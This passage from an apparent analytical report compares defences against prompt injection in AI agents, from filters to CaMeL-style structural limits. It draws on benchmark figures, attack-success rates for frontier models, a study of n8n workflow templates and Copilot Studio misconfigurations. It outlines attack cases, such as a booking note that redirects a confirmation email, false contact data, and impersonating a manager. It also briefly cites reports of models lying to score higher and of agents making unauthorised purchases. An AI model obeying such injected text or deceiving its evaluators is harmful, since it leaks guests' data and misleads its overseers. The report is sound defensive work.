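*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tests three filters and CaMeL on newly generated attack cases. DeBERTa is a small language model used here as a trained detector. PromptArmor uses a large language model to find and remove injected text. MELON reruns the agent with the user's request hidden and treats tool calls that still appear as a sign of injection.

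*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers who adapt to a defence have defeated many published filters. The table includes one of its results, for the trained detector PIGuard.

| Defence | Agent's model | Attack success without and with the defence | Utility under attack without and with the defence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa detector | Llama | 25% → 12.5% | 35% → 22.5% | *The Devil is in the Context*, Nov 2026 |
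| MELON | Llama | 25% → 20% | 35% → 35% | Same |
| PromptArmor | Llama | 25% → 5% | 35% → 35% | Same |
| PromptArmor | GPT-4o mini | 45% → 12.5% | 70% → 75% | Same |
| CaMeL | Llama | 25% → 2.5% | 35% → 25% | Same |
| CaMeL | GPT-4o mini | 45% → 5% | 70% → 32.5% | Same |
| PIGuard | GPT-4o mini | With the defence: 0% for fixed attacks, 28.0% for adapting ones | – | Ma and colleagues, June 2026 |
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | 54.0% → 61.3% | *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Nov 2026 |

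CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate in its comparison, but the test may have been too small for its lead over PromptArmor to be reliable. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which is consistent with about 40 cases per row. At that size, CaMeL would have stopped one more attack than PromptArmor with Llama and three more with GPT-4o mini.

In that comparison, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks GPT-4o mini completed from 70% to 32.5%. On AgentDojo, the share fell only from 84% to 77%. The two results come from different tasks, and GPT-4o mini is an old, small model. The planning model has to write a correct program without seeing the data, and a weak model is probably worse at this.

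Some filters also keep agents from completing legitimate tasks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a detector called PromptGuard that discards any email or document it flags, along with the information the agent needed. Under one attack, an agent with this detector completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks. At the hotel, such a filter would stop the attack in booking 4480 but leave the receptionist without an arrival time. Removing only the suspicious passage avoids this problem, which may be why PromptArmor preserved much more utility.

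A defence can also make an agent more useful during an attack, because an agent that ignores the attacker is more likely to finish the user's task. Progent raised utility under attack from 54.0% to 61.3% but lowered utility without an attack from 79.4% to 76.3%. Attacks on the hotel are rare, so the small loss in ordinary use matters more than the gain under attack.

A fixed set of attacks can make even an undefended model look safe. In *The Devil is in the Context*, attacks on GPT-4o mini with no defence succeeded in 0% of the original cases and 45% of the newly generated ones. The two sets differ in several ways, so the increase can't be attributed to any one of them. But a vendor that tested only on the original cases could have reported that its filter let nothing through.

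Structural defences can also do worse on new benchmarks. *MetaPI* (2026) tested defences on newly built benchmarks, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as one of the agents' models. Four defences with reported attack success near zero on benchmarks such as AgentDojo did not match that result on the new ones. They included PromptArmor, MELON and DRIFT, a structural defence that restricts an agent's tool calls to a plan derived from the user's request.

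Still, the adaptive tests somewhat favour structural limits. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks very low on a GPT-4o mini agent, and Progent was the only one of them that Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks did not weaken. They conclude that constraining the agent's actions can give real protection, but that most of the ten defences they tested either were insecure or made the agent considerably less useful.

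### What CaMeL doesn't cover

An attacker can supply false data instead of an instruction. In the hotel's case, an attacker might format part of a booking note to look like the guest's contact details. The planned steps would stay the same, but the confirmation would go to the wrong address.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks of this kind on three versions of CaMeL:

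| Version | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 49.1% |
| CaMeL without rules on data | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal rules | 23.1% |
| CaMeL with strict rules | 0% |

Separating the planning model from the data only cut successful attacks by about half, because the second model still sometimes extracted the wrong value from the data. The normal rules added little protection. The strict version of the rules also tracks indirect influence. If a program sends an email only when a note mentions a cot, the strict version treats the note as having influenced the email, even though the email contains none of the note's text.

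This is the best result for any structural defence in these tests, but the strict version worked because its rules were precise, and the paper warns that complete rules are much harder to write for real systems. The researchers also had to extend the rules to cover the answer shown to the user, because otherwise a note could give the receptionist a false arrival time without affecting any tool call.

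*MetaPI* points to the same weakness. In one of its test environments, attacks that deflected an action succeeded more often than attacks that injected a new one. Fixing the sequence of steps does little to stop deflection, but fixing the recipient prevents one important form of it.

Like most of the other design patterns, CaMeL trusts the user's request. It would look up booking 4472 for the user posing as the night manager unless a rule tied the booking number to the person asking.

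Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to such agents and finds that some attacks still succeed within the fixed plan. Extra checks on what the agent sees missed some attacks when narrow and blocked too much ordinary work when broad.

### Attack success against the newest models

This dispute would matter less if a model could reliably ignore injected text. Developers report progress toward this in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Several of the figures come from Gray Swan, a company that tests models and collects attacks through public competitions with cash prizes. Its main measure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

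OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the result for 1,810 Gray Swan attacks in coding, tool use and computer use. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, the July predecessor of Opus 5.5. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report more recent results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

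| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan's tracker, late 2026 |
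| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | Gray Swan's tracker, late 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Gray Swan's tracker, late 2026 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Gray Swan's tracker, late 2026 |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice, at 27.0% and 20.0%, because the companies reported different sets of attacks. For the same reason, the table doesn't show that Astra is four times as vulnerable as Opus 5. Comparisons within one source are safer. OpenAI and Anthropic both cut the attack success rate by more than half from one model to the next, and the tracker shows a very wide range among models sold at the same time.

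Anthropic's models came close behind the two Gemini models in the tracker. The tracker also lists GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, so OpenAI's September figure no longer describes its newest model. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself. It developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, but there is no obvious sign of favouritism, since Nvidia's Nemotron model has the worst result in the table.

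Prompt injection is much more likely to succeed when an attacker can make repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on an older model in an earlier Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the figure for 100 would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

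The actual 63% suggests that some situations are much more vulnerable than others. A persistent attacker eventually succeeds in the weak ones and may never succeed in the rest. The hotel therefore can't learn much about which kind it has built from an average over many situations.

The success of attacks also depends on the kind of agent. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without Anthropic's safeguards and in 57.1% with them.

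Safeguards did much better around a later model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that they reduced attack success against an Opus 4.8 browser agent from 31.5% per attempt to 0.5%. This is good evidence for adding protection around a model, and it supports the case for filters.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That is impressive, but a sample of this size can't establish an attack success rate of zero. If attacks worked in 2.3% of all such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would contain no successful attacks about one time in 20.

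### Whether a better model can replace the other controls

A text filter becomes less valuable as the model improves, because a better model does much the same job of recognising text meant to redirect the agent.

In the earlier example, the hotel faces ten attacks in a season and its detector catches 95% of them. If the model follows half of the injections it receives, the detector reduces the expected number of successful attacks from 5 to 0.25. Astra scored 99.79% for resistance to indirect injection in OpenAI's own automated tests. At that rate, the hotel could expect about 0.02 successful attacks in a season without the detector and 0.001 with it. With either model, the detector would also flag about 100 honest guests.

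The 99.79% is probably optimistic for this purpose, because OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker and measured the result with tests from the same programme. Gray Swan's figure of 8.5% within 15 attempts is more independent and less reassuring. A hotel could reasonably keep the filter and reconsider if it flags only legitimate guests.

A model trained on more attacks is not necessarily harder to hijack. Help Net Security reports a small experiment in which researchers retrained one copy of a model on 7,132 successful attacks and another on 4,282. In 40 deliberately difficult cases, the worst attack hijacked the first copy 19 times and the second 11 times. The researchers say this is because the larger collection consisted mostly of the same few attacks in different words.

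A better model is a poor substitute for limits on tools. Astra scored 99.99% on OpenAI's tests of direct attempts to override a builder's instructions, but the person posing as the night manager can ask about booking 4472 without trying to override anything, and no amount of training lets the model know who is asking.

Models also make harmful choices without a prompt injection. OpenAI tested Astra on office tasks that it had made difficult with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Even with instructions on when to ask the user for approval, Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 3.0% of runs, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks were harder than normal work, so the rates would be lower in practice. A tool with no recipient or price field would prevent some of these mistakes, whatever their cause.

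Finally, changing the model removes any protection that came from it, but the fixed recipient would still work. In n8n the change takes a few clicks, and a hotel might make it to save money. The tracker's results suggest that switching from Gemini 4 Argon to Nemotron would raise attack success within 15 attempts from 2.3% to 94.3%.

### What carries over to low-code workflows

Progent's result is probably the most relevant to the hotel, because the hotel's limits also use ordinary software to refuse tool calls that fall outside what the task needs. But *Agent-Sentry* (2026) explains that both Progent and CaMeL need a full specification for each environment, and that Progent's lists of permitted and forbidden actions come from inspecting that environment's data. This gives Progent's rules an advantage, since a builder who hasn't thought of the price field won't write a rule for it.

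The hotel has an advantage because its builder has to consider only three tools and a handful of tasks, whereas AgentDojo covers office work, banking, travel and team chat. The loss of utility may also be smaller than on AgentDojo for the hotel's routine tasks, though it could easily be larger for open-ended ones.

CaMeL itself is harder to transfer. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left it out of one benchmark because connecting it would have required replacing the core of the defence. *Agent-Sentry* found it too expensive to run on a large set of cases.

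*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even CaMeL's restricted Python is too flexible for strong guarantees about where information goes, and proposes a simpler language with limited loops and explicit conditions. A main path in n8n made of fixed steps and If nodes is fairly close to such a language, but it lacks CaMeL's labels for the origin of each value, so the builder has to choose every source by hand.

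Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user told the agent to do whatever the content required, with a request like "deal with this email", than when the user named an action, with a request like "move booking 4471 to Friday". This finding applies to almost any agent. The staff assistant, for example, could ask the receptionist to name the change she wants before it reads a pasted email.

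The filter results transfer less well to n8n, since none of these figures is for its Guardrails node. The node's model-based jailbreak check is closer in method to PromptArmor than to PIGuard, but it gives a verdict on the whole text instead of removing the suspicious part.

The best model figures should be read with similar caution. Anthropic's result of zero for browser agents applies to its own software and the safeguards built into it. A builder who connects the same model to an n8n agent node may not get those safeguards.

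PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is the closest thing to a workflow test. The company, which shares its name with the filter, tests models on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It says *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, but this conflicts with the 2.5% in Gray Swan's tracker, and the company has an interest in showing that models remain vulnerable. *FrontierBreach* compares models, so it can't show whether a filter or a structural limit would have protected the workflow.

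### A test that would settle the dispute

In a fair test, the testers would build four versions of the hotel's assistant on the same model: one with the original tools, one with the original tools and a filter, one with restricted tools, and one with restricted tools and a filter. They would then repeat the test with a cheaper model, since many builders will choose one.

The ordinary tasks should include awkward ones, such as a guest with an allergy, two requests in one message, and a request to send a copy to a sister. The attacks should arrive through the chat, the notes field and memory. Attackers should know which controls they face, and testers should measure results at limits of 1, 15 and 100 attempts. Testers should also count a disclosed booking as harm, even if no email goes out.

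The samples would have to be larger than in most of the studies above. Testers would need about 300 independent attacks, all unsuccessful, to show with 95% confidence that the attack success rate is below 1%. They would need around 500 tasks per version to reliably detect a drop in completed tasks from 84% to 77%, or fewer if they compared the versions task by task.

If the filtered version with the original tools still stopped nearly every attack after 100 attempts, and completed clearly more tasks than the restricted version, the case for strict limits would be much weaker. If its attack success rate rose with each further attempt while the restricted version's stayed near zero, a builder could no longer use the filter to justify leaving the recipient field open. Testing all four versions would also show whether a filter adds anything once the tools are restricted. Existing comparisons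 can't show this because they test one defence at a time.

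## Whether the people who build these workflows apply the controls

A fixed recipient or an approval gate protects the hotel only if the assistant's builder, who works at the front desk, adds it. n8n leaves most of these choices to the builder. Microsoft also lets company administrators make them, and it sets some safe defaults. Which approach is better depends partly on what builders do when nobody requires a control. The largest body of evidence on that comes from n8n's public templates.

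### What 6,003 shared workflows contain

Tang and colleagues collected templates that n8n users published for others to copy. They kept those with at least one language-model component, then removed duplicates and workflows too incomplete to do anything. This left 6,003 workflows with 104,743 working nodes.

n8n stores each workflow as a file that lists the nodes, their settings and the connections between them. The researchers' program read these files and picked out model nodes, external actions (such as sending an email), control nodes (such as If, Switch and Guardrails) and human approval. It counted approval only when the signs were explicit, such as an approval node or the phrase "wait for approval". The word "review" wasn't enough, which is sensible, since a workflow that summarises hotel reviews contains it too.

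The program started at each model node and followed the connections forward for up to six steps. It recorded whether it reached an external action and which nodes it passed on the way, then gave the whole workflow one label.

| What the program found | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model output reaches an external action through workflow logic | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Model output reaches an external action with no logic or approval found | 1,592 | 26.52% |
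| No path from a model to an external action | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| Model output reaches an external action through human approval | 167 | 2.78% |
| No model node that the program could trace | 372 | 6.20% |

The researchers also inspected 200 workflows by hand and report that the program had captured the workflows' paths correctly. They don't give an error count for this check, though they report that the labels in a separate task were right for 192 of 200 workflows. The inspection shows that the program followed its rules, but it didn't test whether those rules measure safety.

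The study also found error handling in 1,829 workflows, but could link it to a model's output in only 684, or 11.4% of all the workflows studied. Its program traced back from each error setting until it reached a model, a tool or another error handler, and counted the setting only if it reached a model first.

Most of these settings retry a failed node or let the workflow continue without it. They wouldn't help with the note in booking 4480, where no node fails. Continuing after an error could even let an attack through if the failed node was a screening check. The figure of 684 therefore reflects how carefully builders handle faulty output more than how well they resist attacks.

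### What the percentages measure

Each workflow has only one label. Human approval takes priority over logic, which takes priority over an unchecked path, so a workflow with one approved email and five unapproved database writes would count as human-gated. The 26.52% is therefore a minimum for the share of workflows with an unchecked path that the program could have found. The 2,676 workflows labeled logic or approval may also contain such paths, so the true share could be as high as 71.10%, even without counting paths longer than six steps.

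The "logic" label is also very broad. It covers output parsers, which only turn the model's text into separate fields and would accept an attacker's email address just as they would a guest's. It also covers a Switch node that chooses between Slack and email without checking anything about the message.

Tang and colleagues describe one workflow with much better checks. It takes invoices that staff upload to Slack and uses a Claude model to extract the supplier and the amounts. Ordinary nodes then repair the format, remove duplicates and compare the invoice with existing records, and a person decides unclear cases. But the researchers point out that none of these checks fully compares the extracted values with the original invoice. If text hidden in the invoice made the model report a wrong but plausible amount, it could pass the checks.

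Other features of the method make the situation look worse than it is. An external action can be a new row in the builder's own database, and the program didn't check whether an outsider could write the text that the model reads. An outsider can't inject instructions into a workflow that drafts a marketing message every Monday from the builder's own notes. Fendley and colleagues confirmed attacks on only eight templates in the same gallery, though that count is also a minimum.

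For agents, the biggest gap concerns tools. The researchers analysed the main connections separately from the tool links, and their search for external actions almost certainly ignored the tool links, though they don't say so outright. The main path of the hotel's original assistant ends at the agent node, so the assistant would belong to the 22.71% with no path to an external action. The paper calls this group "low autonomy", although the assistant can rewrite any booking and email anyone.

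The same gap affects the count of approvals. The program would probably have missed an approval gate on the hotel's "send email" tool, because the gate sits on a tool link. A separate part of the study found 696 set-ups that, like the hotel's, combine a model, memory and tools, and another 1,016 with tools but no memory. It doesn't show how many of these set-ups have an approval gate.

The files also omit limits that builders set outside n8n. If the hotel's database login can't write to the price field, the workflow file won't show it. Public templates are often tutorials, and their authors may leave out an approval step to keep the example short. A company that adopts the template might add one or might copy it unchanged.

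The study suggests that human approval is rare on the main path of the workflows people share, but we can't use it to estimate what fraction of working agents lack protection.

### Ten common mistakes in Copilot Studio

In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender researchers published a list of ten misconfigurations they see in companies' agents, which they trace to four causes. Several misconfigurations fit more than one cause, so the grouping below is approximate.

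| Cause | Mistakes | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Too much exposure | Sharing the agent with the whole organisation; requiring no login | Share with specific groups; enforce a login by policy |
| Weak limits on accounts | Running tools with the builder's own account; writing passwords or keys into the agent | Use each user's account; keep secrets in a separate store such as Azure Key Vault |
| Unsafe choices left to the model or builder | Letting the model choose email recipients; sending raw web requests; giving the agent no instructions | Fix the recipients or approve certain domains; use official connectors; write clear instructions; turn on Defender's check before tool calls |
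| No upkeep | Leaving unused agents and connections in place; forgetting old Model Context Protocol tools; keeping agents whose owner has left | Review the inventory regularly; remove or quarantine what nobody needs; appoint a new owner |

Three of these mistakes also appear, in similar form, in the hotel's original assistant. Its public chat has no login, its model can choose any email recipient, and it uses one powerful account to open every booking.

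Fixing the recipient in advance is a stronger control than giving the model written instructions, because nothing the model reads can change the recipient. Written instructions didn't stop Tenable's travel agent from disclosing card details.

Microsoft says it observes these mistakes "in the wild" but gives no frequencies. Its main example is a hypothetical help desk agent that a member of the support team connects to a company database. The team member then turns off the login because only colleagues are supposed to use the agent. According to Microsoft, this agent has more than half of the ten problems, and a security team would rarely get an alert about it.

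Microsoft's list also advertises Defender, but for each mistake it includes ready-made searches that Defender customers can run on their own agents. A company can use these to count its misconfigured agents, although Microsoft hasn't published a total.

### Leaving the choice to the builder

On n8n's forum, Vaishnavi_Gudur first asked for a scan before memory writes to be built into the agent node. Another member doubted that such protection belongs in n8n's core and suggested making it optional. Vaishnavi_Gudur agreed and proposed a separate "Memory Guard" node that builders could add where they need it and set to block, warn or log.

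A workflow that summarises its owner's files may not need the scan, and leaving it out avoids the delay and false alarms. Outside developers could also build the node without waiting for n8n, as a reply in the thread recommends.

Only someone who already knows about attacks through memory will look for the node. Adding it would also take more work than the proposal suggests, because the builder would first have to replace the agent node's attached memory with separate nodes. A front-desk employee who has never heard of these attacks is unlikely to do all this.

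### Rules set by an administrator

Microsoft Copilot Studio agents belong to environments, which are workspaces with their own rules. An administrator can block connectors for a whole environment, disable single actions such as sending email, and limit how many people a builder may share an agent with. Administrators can also require a login when an agent uses a connector or an action. One sensible arrangement is to allow raw web requests in environments where builders experiment but block them in those where customers use the finished agents.

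Such rules protect agents whose builders know nothing about prompt injection, but they can also block legitimate actions. Disabling the email action would stop the leak through booking 4480, but it would also stop every confirmation email. A rule about connectors also can't restrict guests to their own bookings, because that depends on the hotel's data and login system.

Administrators can also believe a rule is working when it isn't. Microsoft says in an undated support article that users could publish agents without a login "despite attempts to enforce authentication settings". It directs administrators to further settings in other products. A large company may have someone who can find all of these settings, but at a small hotel the administrator is probably the front-desk employee who built the assistant.

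### Safe defaults

A default protects people who have no administrator and never open the settings page. According to Microsoft, new Copilot Studio agents require a Microsoft login by default. Builders who remove the login or switch to their own account get a warning before publishing.

Microsoft's descriptions of its defaults don't quite agree, however. According to the February list, agents can lack a login because a builder left them in their default state, and some tools use the builder's account by default. Yet the same page lists the defaults as a Microsoft login and the user's own account. Perhaps older agents or particular tools started with different settings. A company should check its existing agents instead of assuming they have the current defaults.

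A default can also be wrong for a legitimate use. Hotel guests don't have accounts in the hotel's Microsoft system, so a public assistant can't require that login. The builder of a harmless parking chatbot would then see the same warning as the builder of one that opens customer records. If most warnings concern harmless agents, builders will probably learn to click past them.

A default also doesn't help much if one click undoes it. In n8n, the model can't fill in a tool's fields by default, but the person who built the hotel's workflow let it fill in all of them. A stronger default would make the dangerous option slower to turn on, for example by asking the builder to list permitted recipients before the model can choose among them.

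Neither Tang and colleagues nor Microsoft compared how the same builders behave under different defaults, so the best division of responsibility remains a matter of judgement. Some choices are dangerous in almost any business, such as letting an anonymous visitor's messages determine where an email goes. A platform or an administrator can restrict those choices without knowing how a hotel works. But only the builder knows which guest owns which booking, or when the hotel owes a refund, so the builder has to set those rules.

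### Searching for dangerous paths before publication

A platform could also run a program on each workflow before it goes live, to find any path from text that an outsider may have written to a tool that can do harm, and report those without a suitable check. This can catch risky combinations that a review of each setting separately would miss. A public chat may be fine on its own, and so may an email tool with an open recipient field, but the hotel's assistant combines the two with access to every booking.

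Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Audit*, describe a program of this type for agents written in Python:

1. It marks the inputs of each tool, and anything the model returns, as untrusted.
2. It follows these values through the code to see whether they reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command or querying a database.
3. It lowers its confidence in a finding if the code cleans or checks the value on the way.
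4. It sorts the findings by confidence, from those that should block publication to those that it hides as likely false alarms.

Agent Audit also searches for exposed passwords and reads configuration files for tools that use the Model Context Protocol. On 22 samples containing 42 known flaws, it found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. Semgrep, a general-purpose code checker, found 10 of the flaws and raised no false alarms. Agent Audit scanned about 22,000 lines of code in under a second, so a platform could run it every time the code changes.

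The result is encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark themselves. More than half of the flaws were exposed passwords or configuration mistakes, which a program can find without tracing a value's path through the code. Agent Audit also stops tracing a value when it passes from one function to another, and long paths are where a human reviewer would most want help.

Agent Audit did worse in a test by another team. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentLens* that it found no confirmed vulnerabilities in Langflow, while their own program, AgentLens, found 11. Like Agent Audit, AgentLens looks for suspicious paths, but it then writes test inputs, runs the agent with its usual protections and counts only the flaws it can trigger. On five coding agents, it tested an average of 14 paths each and confirmed about nine vulnerabilities, taking around 40 minutes per agent. Lv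 and colleagues designed AgentLens, so their comparison needs repeating. It also concerns Langflow's own code, which Langflow's developers have to fix, not the workflows people build with it.

### Why a path isn't yet a flaw

Reviewing the paths from an agent's users to its tools can produce far too many warnings, because every useful agent has such a path. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) analysed 67 collections of agent code and found 23,866 operations that could do harm, such as running a command or deleting a file. Its analysis program found a path from an input to the operation in 41.15% of cases and a possible check in 12.88%.

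Cui's program looks mainly at nearby code, so it can miss a check in another part of the software or in the server's settings. Its results therefore don't show that most dangerous operations lack protection. For calls to external tools, the closest match to an n8n agent's tools, the program found an input path in only 11.28% of cases and a check in 1.37%. Cui warns that such differences reflect the program and the chosen code, not how common vulnerabilities are.

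Cui also reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was still awaiting disclosure, and existing protections kept the other 20 from counting as vulnerabilities. The cases weren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate, and the paper hasn't been peer reviewed. But the cases do show why a reviewer needs to know what protects a tool as well as who can reach it. At the hotel, both the original lookup and the version tied to a verified guest let the chat reach the booking database, but only the original lets a stranger open booking 4472.

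*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) suggests that taking existing checks into account helps when scanning workflows for vulnerabilities. Doing so reduced the number of problems its program reported from 881 to 519 across 13,392 GitHub workflows that use AI agents. The program handled about 18 workflows a second, which is fast enough to review a whole gallery.

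Of these tests, the one on GitHub is the closest to n8n, though programmers write those workflows as text. In *AgentFlow*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) found 238 risky paths from prompts to tools in 5,399 agent programs, but they explicitly excluded low-code agents. Some of this analysis should be easier on a canvas, because n8n's nodes are standard parts and the workflow file shows which fields the model fills in. A program could quite reliably list every email tool that lets the model fill in the recipient.

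Judging conditions would be harder. One If node may compare a booking number with the guest's verified session, while another only tests whether a message is empty. A program that looks only for an If node would accept both, so it would have the same weakness as the "logic" label in the n8n study.

The builder also has to understand the warning. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) cites earlier research in which professional developers avoided code checkers because the warnings didn't give them enough context to act. The warning "untrusted data reaches sensitive sink" would give a front-desk employee even less context. A better warning would be "Anyone who books a room could make this assistant email other guests' details. Send only to the address on the booking."

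A builder in a hurry can ignore a warning and publish anyway. If the platform blocks publication instead, someone has to decide on exceptions, such as a staff assistant that needs to email new addresses. In a large company, an administrator can do that, and Microsoft already recommends controlled steps between development and production. At the hotel, the employee would be approving their own exception. n8n could help that employee more by blocking publication of any chat that requires no login if its agent can both open customer records and choose an email's recipient.
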